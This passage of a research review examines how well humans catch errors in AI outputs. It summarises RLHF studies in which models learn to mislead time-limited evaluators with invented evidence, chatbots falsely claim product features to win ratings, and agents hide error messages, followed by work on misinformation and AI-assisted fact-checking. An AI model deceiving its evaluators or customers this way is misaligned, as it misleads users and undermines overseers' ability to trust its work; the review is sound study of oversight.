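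Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes with both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 4,000-word passage, so the readers could only search it for support. People with unlimited time had settled the same questions, so much of the difficulty in the reading task came from the time limit.

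Training also made that search harder. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One wrong answer about open-access publishing included made-up statistics on the British and Australian economies, which the evaluator gave as a reason to agree.

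The trained model's wrong programs had a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied more on tests. The programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One of them passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%. Although it passed more tests, the untrained model's program was easier to reject because its clear layout made the mistake easy to see.

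Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the imperfect scores. This suggests that the flawed scores, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues described their method as a "standard RLHF pipeline". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in ‘Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF’ valid?* They read the code and reran part of the reading experiment. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the model in training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument,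 without any of the story.

A reward model in that position can only judge plausibility, no matter how careful the people it imitates were. A model that can't work out the answer can raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then corrected the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could fit the whole text, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original run ended at about 50%.

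To find out which change mattered, the critics kept the new model and instructions but withheld the full stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the stories explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the training score rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This weakens the critics' summary, which attributes the whole pattern to the missing stories. The new model or the new instructions must also have mattered, and the critics did not test those separately.

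The original authors replied that the flaws were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators often have no time to check a long article, so a reward model that isn't given the article imitates them. They had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They added that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do it. They called the study a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a fault to study that fault.

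Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices. (An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but a reader could easily miss that.) They also point out that in the earlier research the paper cites as precedent, judges without the full story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of judges who cannot check answers, but it does not support the claim about ordinary RLHF. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would normally give the model the story.

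The programming result is harder to dismiss. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics did not rerun the training with these faults corrected, but they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect. Another weakness is that no person rated the programs during training. The score came from two automatic tests that the researchers chose to resemble what human evaluators do.

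The critics did not repeat the human study either, and their objections do not undermine the judgments it recorded. Even before RLHF, screened evaluators with money at stake accepted 41–47% of wrong answers and about 30% of wrong programs. These figures and the higher ones after training are still valid observations of people working under tight time limits, and the increase shows that such people accept wrong answers more often when the argument is better. The objections do cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would have improved the arguments for wrong answers in this way.

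Nobody has shown the corrected model's answers to evaluators, so its remaining errors might also be more convincing than before. People would not necessarily be worse off, because the model makes fewer errors. If 28% of its answers are wrong and evaluators accepted 70.2% of those, the rate in the original study, they would wrongly accept about 20% of all its answers. At the start of training, with 51% of answers wrong and an acceptance rate of 46.7%, the figure would have been about 24%. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two different models, but it shows why the rate at which evaluators accept errors has to be considered together with the model's accuracy.

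### A shop assistant with simulated customers

A second experiment found a larger change in a model's honesty, but it did not use human ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. It tested models from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a chatbot helped customers choose between three products. Only the chatbot could see the list of each product's features. The customer asked for a particular feature, chose a product and rated the chatbot before finding out whether the chosen product had that feature.

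Another AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer and provided the ratings instead of humans, so the results show what training on immediate satisfaction can do but not how often real customers would reward the same behaviour.

The researchers used an AI judge to classify the chatbot's claims about the cheapest product. When the chatbot's list did not specify whether the product had the requested feature, the share of answers claiming that it did rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the share falsely claiming that it did rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. More than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating.

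In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model usually couldn't have known the right answer. Here the chatbot often had it. To test whether training had confused the model about the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each statement. They then calculated a "bullshit index":

1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between that probability and whether the chatbot asserted the statement to the customer. An index near 0 means that claims follow the model's own estimates closely (or reliably contradict them, as a liar's would), and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not so much lost track of the truth as stopped reporting it. That depends on multiple-choice probabilities being a good measure of what a model believes, which is open to question.

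The simulated customers became more satisfied during training, but their outcomes got worse. *RLHS* scored each outcome at −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The average score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing.

When the simulated customers learned how their purchase had turned out before giving a rating, training raised the score above zero. They could check the chatbot's claims against the outcome. The researchers also ran a study with human participants, who made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on these later ratings.

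### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People who supervise AI agents often cannot see everything an agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves how this affects RLHF. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator takes a clean log as a sign that the installation worked, training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

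In a hypothetical example, a careful installation method succeeds 60% of the time and displays any error, while a quick method succeeds 30% of the time and hides every error. Evaluators who see an error know that the installation failed, and those who see a clean log put the chance of success at 80%. Their average estimate is therefore 48% for the careful method (0.6 × 0.8) and 80% for the quick one, whose logs are always clean. They rate the quick method higher even though it succeeds half as often.

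The general argument needs only a few steps. Call the true value of what an agent did *G*, and the value an evaluator expects from the visible part *G*ₒ. Given unlimited ratings, standard RLHF favours the agent with the highest average *G*ₒ. An evaluator overestimates an outcome when *G*ₒ is above *G* and underestimates it when *G*ₒ is below. Averaged over everything an agent does,

*G*ₒ − *G* = overestimation − underestimation

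The agent that looks best has an average *G*ₒ at least as high as that of the agent that is best. If it is actually worse, its average *G* is lower, so the left side of the equation is larger. The right side must be larger too, which means more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation "deceptive inflation". An agent may also reduce underestimation by wasting effort on displaying its good work, which they call "overjustification".

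The proof assumes an evaluator who cares about the right things and reasons sensibly from what they see, though with some random mistakes. Paying that person more to study the log would not help, since the log doesn't contain the error. Knowing the agent's habits would help, because an evaluator who knew that the quick method fails 70% of the time would stop trusting its clean logs. Developers who know exactly what evaluators see and believe can sometimes correct the ratings to account for this. In other cases, the same ratings fit several different true values, and no correction can determine which one is right.

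The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also assumes the agent is the best possible by the evaluator's standards, while real training may stop well short of that.

### Tests from 2026

Research from 2026 has not settled how large the effect is in ordinary training, partly because much of it replaces the human evaluator with an AI judge or an automatic score. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), for example, used only AI-written answers to maths problems and had no human subjects.

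*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy score, and by the end of training, gains in the score no longer went with correct answers. This looks like the effect Wen and colleagues described, but the failure was much more visible. The model's answers ran on until they hit the length limit and often never gave a verdict in the required format, which a person reading them would probably have noticed. The missing verdicts accounted for the entire fall in accuracy. Among the few questions the model did answer in the required format, accuracy was about ten points higher than before, though the test had only 84 questions.

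*ContextRL* (2026) collected wrong answers that an AI reward model had confidently accepted, then had reward models judge them again with varying amounts of reference material. With more material, the judges caught more errors, and a smaller judge came closer to matching a much larger one. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on sets of supposedly correct answers, up to 30% of which were wrong. As the share of wrong answers rose, the models did worse on most tests, especially those of reasoning. Missed errors can therefore make a model less capable even if they do not make it more persuasive.

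## Why do people accept and share false news?

Research on false news helps to separate inattention, lack of skill and motive as reasons for missing an error. It began with the puzzle of why people share stories on social media that hardly anyone could believe. Some researchers concluded that partisans knowingly share falsehoods that help their side. Others argue that most people would rather not spread falsehoods but don't think about accuracy as they scroll.

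### Judging a headline and sharing it

*Understanding and reducing the spread of misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), a working paper, first made the case that people share false news through inattention. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) then made it in *Nature*. Both papers begin with the same experiment, on about 1,000 Americans who sometimes share political news. The researchers showed them 36 headlines from social media, each with a picture and an opening sentence. Half the stories were true and half fabricated, and each favoured either Democrats or Republicans. One group said whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it.

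| Difference between headlines | Effect on "accurate" answers | Effect on "would share" answers |
|---|---|---|
| True rather than false | +55.9 points | +5.9 points |
| Favourable to the reader's party | +10.1 points | +19.3 points |

Whether a headline was true greatly affected whether people judged it accurate, but had very little effect on whether they would share it. For example, 15.7% of Republicans thought the false headline "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests" was accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

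The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups, asking one whether headlines were accurate and the other about sharing them. When false headlines suited the reader's party, 18.2% of answers in the first group called them accurate, while 37.4% in the second favoured sharing them. Because random assignment makes the groups comparable, at least about half of the answers favouring sharing must, chance aside, have come from people who would not have called the headline accurate if asked. The experiment can't show that any one person was willing to share a headline they disbelieved, since nobody answered both questions.

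Afterwards, participants most often said that it was "extremely important" to share only accurate news. Yet those who called it very or extremely important would still have considered sharing 27.7% of the false headlines. Either hypocrisy or distraction could explain this result.

When asked about accuracy, these participants did far better than the crowd workers who missed most of the errors in Hosking and colleagues' assertive AI outputs. They answered "to the best of your knowledge" from a headline, a picture and a sentence, so most of them were presumably judging plausibility. Judging plausibility works well when the false stories are outlandish, so the materials probably explain much of the difference.

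### How much of the sharing is inattention?

Pennycook and colleagues ran another experiment to measure how much each cause contributes to the sharing of false headlines. The control group only said how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines. The other group rated each headline's accuracy just before answering the same question, so they couldn't overlook accuracy. The control group was willing to share about 30% of the false headlines, compared with about 15% for the other group, according to MIT News.

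Let *F* be the share of false headlines that the control group would pass on, and *T* the share in the group that rated accuracy first. Let *a* be the fraction of the headlines in *T* that participants had rated accurate. The researchers then calculated:

inattention = (*F* − *T*) / *F*

confusion = *aT* / *F*

preference = (1 − *a*)*T* / *F*

The control group would share about 30 of every 100 false headlines. When participants are asked about accuracy, they would share about 15 fewer, and this difference counts as inattention. They believe about ten of the remaining 15, which count as confusion. They would share the last five despite thinking they are false, which counts as preference. The exact proportions were 51.2% inattention, 33.1% confusion and 15.8% preference.

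These figures, which come from 398 people, are uncertain. The plausible range is 38–62% for inattention and 25–42% for confusion. Because the ranges overlap, the experiment doesn't establish which is larger. Pennycook and colleagues had also registered a simpler test for the experiment and devised this calculation after running it.

The method may also exaggerate inattention. Someone who has just called a headline false may be embarrassed to say they would share it. They might have known all along that it was false, but the formula counts their reduced willingness to share it as evidence of earlier inattention.

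The 15.8% also doesn't capture the full effect of partisanship, because it covers only people who would share what they believe to be false. A partisan who believes a false story because it suits their side counts as confused, and Pennycook and colleagues list politically motivated reasoning as a possible source of confusion. The one-third that they attribute to confusion therefore includes both ignorance and political motivation.

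### What a reminder about accuracy does

An accuracy prompt brings accuracy to mind without saying what is true. In the most common version, participants rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline, supposedly as a pretest for another study. They then say how likely they would be to share a series of other headlines. If people were knowingly ignoring accuracy, the prompt should change nothing. Researchers measure its effect on sharing discernment:

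average willingness to share true headlines − average willingness to share false headlines

The subtraction guards against mistaking caution for judgement.

In two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, the prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by five to six points on a 100-point scale, with no clear effect on true ones, and discernment at least doubled. In a third experiment, asking people to rate the first headline's humor made no difference, so rating a headline isn't enough by itself. The prompt had the most effect on the false headlines that other people had found hardest to believe.

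Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled 20 experiments that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included 11 that they had not published, which guards against reporting only the successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share was as follows:

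| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

Pennycook and Rand report that prompts increased discernment by 72%, a large percentage because discernment started so close to zero. Prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10%, leaving it at about three-quarters of the willingness to share true ones. Combining several prompts roughly doubled the effect. Prompts worked better on more attentive participants, probably because a reminder does little for someone who is hardly reading.

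### Replications and field tests

Independent researchers have found smaller effects. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated a COVID-19 headline experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020). They found no effect among their first 701 participants. They then collected more data, as planned, and found an effect about half the size of the original among all 1,583 participants. Even this evidence is weak, because they tested the data twice without correcting for it, and a Bayesian analysis found the results only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it didn't. FORRT's page on the original paper, part of an atlas of replications, classes the outcomes of this replication and a second one in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States as mixed.

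It is also unclear how long a prompt's effect lasts. Priming effects often fade within seconds, and in the Association for Psychological Science's *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek suggested that decay and partisanship might explain the small effect. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decay from one headline to the next in their pooled data, but a survey covers only a short period. In a separate 2022 review, *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, they acknowledged that researchers still needed to study how long the effects last and whether people get used to the prompts.

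The two camps tested the role of partisanship in an adversarial collaboration, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways, for example by changing the definition of a partisan. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 analyses. A reminder about accuracy should not help people who knowingly put party before truth, so this improvement is evidence against that motive as the main explanation. Partisanship could still weaken the effect, which differed significantly by party in half of the analyses, and the single-headline prompt worked better on Democrats.

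Surveys record only what people say they would share. Pennycook and colleagues therefore sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The message asked how accurate one non-political headline was. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sites these users linked to rose by 2.1%, or by an estimated 4.8% on days when they would post. The researchers abandoned their registered analyses, which did not correctly account for days without posts. They ran 192 alternative analyses and found a significant improvement in 82% of them.

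*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with advertisements prompting people to think about accuracy. In the first, on 33 million Facebook users, those who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share it in the hour after seeing an advertisement. In the second, among active Twitter users who had shared misinformation before, three advertisements a day for more than a week reduced the probability of sharing low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3%.

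These experiments used different measures, but together they suggest that a prompt works better the more directly it concerns the item being shared. Asking people whether each headline was accurate halved their sharing of false ones, asking about one unrelated headline cut it by about a tenth, and advertisements cut it by a few per cent.

### Paying people to be right

Paying people to be accurate gives them a new reason to care about accuracy, while a prompt only reminds them of it. Payment can therefore help to separate motive from ignorance, because money can't supply knowledge that people lack and don't look up. Steve Rathje, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 headlines. Half were true, and the researchers had chosen all 16 because Democrats and Republicans disagreed about them. Some participants could earn a dollar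 for getting 15 right, or 50 cents for 13.

In the first experiment, this accuracy incentive raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16, where guessing would give 8. To measure partisan bias, Rathje and colleagues took the headlines each person called true and subtracted the number unfavourable to that person's party from the number favourable to it. This difference fell by 31%, from 1.91 to 1.31.

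Most of the change came from true news that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants accepted 38% of those headlines and paid participants accepted 52%. Across all four experiments pooled, payment had no significant effect on belief in false news, whichever party it favoured. Nor did it significantly reduce belief in any individual false headline. In the terms used for AI evaluators, the bonus made people less likely to reject true claims but did not clearly change the false acceptance rate, which suggests that bonuses may not help evaluators catch errors.

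The experiments suggest that ignorance can't explain all the partisan difference. Unpaid conservatives averaged 9.3 correct answers and unpaid liberals 10.9. Payment raised the conservatives' score to 10.1, about halfway to the unpaid liberals' score. An unpaid group also improved after reading a message that said most others value accuracy and promised feedback on their answers. Acceptance of true news from the other side rose from 35% to 44% with the message and to 49% with payment.

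Paying people for accuracy helped less when they were also paid for a competing goal. In the second experiment, some participants could earn money both for accuracy and for predicting which headlines their own party would like. Their average score, the number of true headlines they accepted minus the number of false ones, was 2.42, compared with 3.01 for people paid only for accuracy and 2.02 for people with no bonus.

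Partisan bias also persists when people are paid for correct answers. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation when the political stakes are high?* (2024) describes research in which Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat promised 10,094 Americans a dollar for each correct answer in quizzes about recent news. Outside election periods, people were 4% more likely to pick out the true story if it favoured their party. Just before the 2020 presidential election, the figure was 11%, even though the dollar was still on offer. Everyone could earn the dollar, so the study can't measure the effect of payment.

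Partisan motives may not always make people less accurate. Martel, Allen and colleagues argue in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that the desire to help one's party and the desire to be accurate operate independently. In their survey, 2,380 Americans looked through a feed of posts, flagged any they believed were false and explained why. The most politically motivated participants were more biased in what they flagged, but they distinguished false posts from true ones at least as well as the others. Participants could choose which posts to challenge, however, and someone who checks only the other side's posts may flag mostly false ones and still miss every error on their own side. An evaluator who has to judge each output they are given can't be selective in this way.

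### Payment compared with tips on checking

Rathje and colleagues' participants mostly worked from the headlines. In *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024) invited people to look for evidence. They showed each of 3,999 UK residents one science post on a mock social network and asked how scientifically valid it was. Participants could leave the page and search for as long as they liked. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is a confident correct answer, people with no incentive averaged 3.87, those who first learned that about seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly averaged 4.01, and those who would earn double their fee for a correct answer averaged 4.22.

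Payment was the only incentive that clearly led more people to search for evidence, and it raised the share by just four percentage points. Even with a bonus available, 85% reported using neither of the search methods the researchers asked about. People who used either method scored 0.54 points higher than people who used neither. Even if searching caused that whole difference, four more searchers in every hundred people would account for only about 0.02 points of the 0.35-point gain in the average score. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps closer reading.

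*Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two earlier experiments that compared payment with instruction. Some participants saw a pop-up with tips from professional fact-checkers, such as looking a claim up on other websites and reading past the first search results. The second experiment had 3,003 participants and used posts from sources that few of them knew.

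| | Correct verdicts | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Tips | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Payment | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Both | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

The tips increased self-reported searching more than payment did, but payment produced more correct verdicts. The small gain in correct verdicts from tips alone could be due to chance. The self-reports are fairly trustworthy, because the researchers tracked whether people left the page, and about 78–87% of those who said they had used the fact-checkers' methods had done so.

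In the model of effort and skill, the tips raised *c*, the chance that an evaluator checks at all. Payment also raised *c*, but it seems to have worked mainly by improving the judgements people made without checking (*g*, for wrong outputs). Many searches may also have been too brief to settle the matter, leaving *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error, low.

In the first experiment, where participants knew many of the sources, neither payment nor tips significantly raised the share of correct verdicts. Participants seem to have relied on the sources' reputations. Two posts, one from BBC News and the other from the Daily Mail, reported the same scientific article in similar words. People judged the BBC version correctly 90.7% of the time and the Daily Mail version 77.3%. Among those who saw the tips, 6.7% followed them when they trusted the source, compared with 20% when they didn't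 know it.

### Did payment change beliefs or only answers?

In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer of Rathje and colleagues' study objected that people who earn money for agreeing with fact-checkers may report what fact-checkers think rather than what they believe themselves. Only 5% of participants admitted to giving answers they didn't believe, but the reviewer asked how many more had done so without admitting it. The reviewer compared the problem to surveys about evolution, in which far more Americans endorse a statement when it includes the words "according to scientists".

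An older experiment supports the objection. In a 2015 study described by Nieman Lab, Democrats and Republicans answered questions about how the economy had performed under past presidents. Paying them about 17 cents per correct answer cut the gap between the parties by more than half. A payment that small is unlikely to have changed what anyone believed, so much of the gap probably came from people giving answers that flattered their party.

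The objection fits false news less well. If people had been endorsing headlines they knew were false, a bonus should have made them stop. Payment hardly changed belief in false headlines that favoured a participant's own party, so most people who accepted these probably believed them, or at least didn't know what a fact-checker would say. Rathje and colleagues also note that their message without money gave people no financial reason to hide their views. But it promised feedback on their accuracy, so some participants may still have tried to match the official answer.

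The science experiments give better evidence of real effort. Paid participants spent about 15 seconds longer on the post, time they wouldn't have needed if they already knew the answer and were only deciding whether to admit it. Ronzani and colleagues also tried to avoid posts on polarised topics, where people have more reason to hide what they think.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

None of these experiments asked people to evaluate AI outputs, so applying their results to that task is an inference. Accuracy prompts work when people are judging something other than accuracy. Someone deciding whether to share a headline may be thinking about whether it is funny or helps their party, just as someone giving a preference rating may be thinking about an answer's warmth or level of detail. Both can overlook an error they would have recognised if asked. Prompts should therefore help preference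 ratings more than factuality ratings, because people rating factuality have already been asked about accuracy.

Even for preference ratings, how much an accuracy prompt helps depends on how well evaluators can recognise errors once they think about accuracy. The news participants could do this well, but Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers could not, even when asked directly about factual errors. Reminding such workers about accuracy while they choose the better answer would probably achieve little. Since the prompts in the news research worked best on the least believable headlines, a prompt might help evaluators reject absurd errors, such as Wu and Aji's example of ten cups of coffee a day, but probably not plausible ones.

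A stronger version would ask evaluators to rate each answer's accuracy before choosing the one they prefer. In the news experiment, asking about each headline's accuracy had by far the largest effect, although some people may only have wanted to appear consistent. That wish would be useful in AI training, because an evaluator who has just marked an answer as false might hesitate to prefer it. But rating each answer would take more time and wouldn't help with errors the evaluator can't see.

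The results on payment are harder to apply to AI evaluation. In the political experiments, payment mainly made people more willing to accept true news from the other side, but a summary or code usually has no political side. The science posts are a closer match, but payment improved judgments of them mostly without leading people to search more. That makes payment less promising for catching AI errors that look right even to a careful reader, so experiments that pay people to judge AI answers are a better guide. Whether paid evaluators are sincere matters less to a developer than to a psychologist, because training uses their verdicts, not their beliefs. But a bonus rewards agreement with the gold label, so evaluators who learn what the employer expects could earn the bonus even when that label is wrong.

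Evaluators who do dozens of tasks a day may also get used to prompts, because they would see them far more often than the survey participants did.

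## What did bonuses, AI help and practice do for people fact-checking a chatbot?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how bonuses, AI help and experience affected people paid to fact-check sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. A bonus for accuracy slowed the evaluators down but hardly changed their overall score. Quotations from web pages raised the score, while an AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong. In a later round, more experienced evaluators did as well without help as earlier ones had with it.

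### Sentences from a real chatbot

*Scalable Oversight*, a talk Bridgers (2024) gave during the project, explains that the team chose fact-checking because false statements are a realistic safety problem, people already struggle to catch them, and truth is arguably more objective than quality or preference. The evaluators were weaker fact-checkers than the AI that would assist them, and the AI was weaker than human experts. This setup imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves, except that experts can still tell the researchers who was right.

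The test set contained 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In the researchers' example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the chatbot attributes the color to phosphorus and nitrogen. The sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate. But "accuracy" in this study means agreement with the trained raters, so an evaluator who found something they had missed would be marked wrong. This is most likely on the hardest sentences, where the evidence is obscure or mixed.

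The evaluators came from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill in fact-checking. Evaluators could search the web, and they earned an hourly rate, so they gained nothing by rushing. The researchers used a tutorial to explain the harm that false statements can do and to ask for quality over quantity, then required evaluators to pass a short quiz. These conditions were much better than those of Google's hurried Bard contractors.

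The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from examples written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. For example, a split of 20 to 13 means a confidence of about 0.61.

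In the first round, evaluators worked on the whole set without help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence received about five verdicts, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

Jain and colleagues do not report results for false and true sentences separately, so there is no false acceptance rate, and a rise in accuracy may not mean that evaluators caught more errors.

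### Sending people the sentences the AI was unsure of

An AI that is more accurate than people overall can still be less accurate on some sentences. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to look for such sentences. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and used the evaluators' majority verdict otherwise. A threshold of about 0.62 gave the best results, with 280 of the 1,918 sentences going to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the evaluators' majority 71.3%.

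People were 10.8 points more accurate on 280 sentences, which makes about 30 more correct verdicts, or 1.6% of the full set of 1,918. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same results they reported, so 89.3% is probably somewhat too high. The problem doesn't seem severe, because a range of thresholds beat the AI alone. The chosen threshold also worked with new human verdicts in a later round, although the sentences and the AI's confidence scores were unchanged.

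### Quotations, verdicts and a debate

The second round had ten groups of evaluators. One worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. They rated the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, but the main results concern the 280 that routing would send to people. Helping evaluators with these 280 was hard because the AI judged them less accurately than people did.

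Individual evaluators without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. A list of search results made little difference (68.7%). When the AI also picked out relevant quotations from those results, accuracy rose to 73.3%, the only clear improvement among the nine kinds of help. With the full report, which added the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the quotations, accuracy was 69.8%. Separating the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong shows why the full report was less useful.

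| What evaluators saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate, worked out from the other two figures in its row.)

With the full report, evaluators did far better when the AI was right but worse than chance when it was wrong. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because similar people scored 61.5% without help on the sentences the AI got wrong. They over-relied on the AI even though the tutorial said that it was still learning and could make mistakes, a notice above the report said that the report could be misleading, and the verdict included the words "could be incorrect".

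The harm was clear only when evaluators saw the AI's overall verdict together with its reasoning or a confidence score. Showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, did no clear harm. Evaluators' accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell when they saw the confidence score, even though the score was fairly well calibrated and indicated that the AI's verdicts on those sentences were uncertain.

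Quotations avoided the problem, probably because they left the conclusion to the evaluator. If an AI finds the right page but misreads it, an evaluator who reads it correctly can still use it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast among people checking AI answers against a document. AI-written explanations made them worse at spotting wrong answers, while retrieved passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy.

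The advantage of quotations may be due to chance, though. If quotations made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would still arise in about one in 43 experiments. The researchers also compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group, which made a chance finding more likely, and they report no correction for this. The quotations group did not do clearly better than the group that saw only search results.

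One of the nine groups read a debate made up of two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These evaluators were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than the group with no help, though the difference may be due to chance. The debate neither misled them when the AI was wrong nor helped them when it was right, so they may have ignored it. This was a poor test of debate as a method of scalable oversight, because the AI had no training in arguing for both sides and evaluators had to read twice as much text as with the next longest form of help.

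Every form of help made evaluators slower than the group that had none, which complicates the idea that over-reliance is a way of saving effort. People who followed a wrong verdict had usually spent extra time on the page, some of it presumably reading the AI's argument. They may still have skipped their own search, but average times don't measure that.

### What the bonus changed

In the bonus experiment, an evaluator who gave at least six verdicts and got at least 80% of them right earned a second hour's pay. The researchers offered this to three new groups: one without help, one with search results and quotations, and one with the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well. Accuracy on the 280 sentences was as follows:

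| What evaluators saw | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of the three differences between the columns is distinguishable from chance. Evaluators with a bonus spent longer on each sentence, by about the same amount whatever help they had, so they do seem to have responded to the money. But their accuracy barely improved, as the model of effort and skill predicts when checking seldom works.

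The one exception was on sentences that the AI got wrong, where evaluators without AI help were right 61.4% of the time with no bonus and 67.1% with one. These sentences were harder for people too, so extra effort may have helped most where there was most room to improve. The result is fragile because a difference this large would appear in about one experiment in twenty even if the bonus did nothing (p = .049), and the researchers made many comparisons. The overall score rose by only 1.6 points, so accuracy on the other sentences must have stayed level or fallen by about a point.

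The bonus did not reduce over-reliance. Among evaluators who could earn it, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on its mistakes than those who saw neither. Jain and colleagues note that this differs from earlier research, in which payment made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Evaluators who wanted the bonus may have thought that following the AI was the best way to earn it. Following it was a mistake on the 280 sentences, but across the whole set the AI was right more often than the evaluators were.

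Quotations also seemed to help less when evaluators were offered a bonus. Among the groups offered one, the group with quotations beat the unassisted group by 3.5 points, compared with 6 points among the groups without a bonus. The 3.5-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that their AI may be less useful to more motivated evaluators. Timing may explain part of the apparent difference, because the two assisted bonus groups worked a week later than everyone else.

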